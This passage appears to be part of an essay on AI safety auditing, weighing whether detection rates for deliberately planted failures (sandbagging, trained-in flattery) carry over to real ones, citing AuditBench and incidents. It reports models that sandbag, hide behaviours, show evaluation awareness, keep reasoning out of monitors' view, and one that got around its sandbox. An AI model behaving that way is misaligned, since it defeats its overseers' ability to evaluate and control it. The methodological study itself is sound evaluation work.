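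The bound no longer holds if the planted failures are harder to find than real ones. The sandbagging models that auditors missed may have been harder to catch than a model that underperforms naturally, and Andrews reported the same problem with hand-planted bugs. An evaluation that misses a failure designed by a skilled team to be missed may still catch ordinary ones. Testers can learn more by planting failures across a range of difficulty, starting with ones that any working evaluation should catch and gradually adding concealment, though real failures may still fall outside that range.

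Critics are more concerned about evaluations that pass. AuditBench warns that a benchmark built on one training method could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model underestimates evaluation awareness, that monitors miss reasoning the model never writes down, and that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

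Planted failures can also be easier to find than real ones if similar models plant them and look for them. In AuditBench, a Claude model wrote the demonstrations of bad behaviour and another Claude model investigated the results. If the kinds of flattery that one model tends to write are also the kinds the other tends to look for, the investigator will find planted flattery more easily than other kinds. Using different families of models to plant and to investigate would reduce this problem, though models from different developers may still miss some of the same failures.

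Defenders of planted failures can answer that testing without them is worse. Souly and colleagues, who planted none, had no confirmed sabotage to tune their judge on and no measured detection rate to report with their clean result. That is a good reason to plant failures, but it doesn't show that the detection rate for planted failures applies to real ones. Both sides can accept a claim such as "this audit found 31% of behaviours trained into Llama from demonstrations". They disagree when a developer shortens it to "this audit finds hidden behaviours".

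The narrow claim holds up against the evidence from AuditBench and the incidents, and so does the claim that an evaluation is insensitive if it misses an easy failure. One auditing tool can be called better than another only if the tools rank the same across several ways of planting failures, and in AuditBench they often didn't. A clean audit does not rule out serious real failures. Anthropic's audits missed the severity of a fault that the models did not conceal, and OpenAI's evaluations did not catch the long-running model that got around its sandbox.

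Developers could test the link between planted and real failures more directly by keeping models that later turn out to have a fault. They could give auditors who haven't heard about the incidents three models: Mythos 5, a model with the same recklessness planted in it, and a sound model for comparison. The auditors would use only the scenarios that existed before the incidents. If they repeatedly caught the planted version and missed Mythos 5, the planted failure was too easy to find. A handful of such cases would leave wide margins of error, but they would start a collection like the one Just and colleagues used to compare artificial bugs with real ones.
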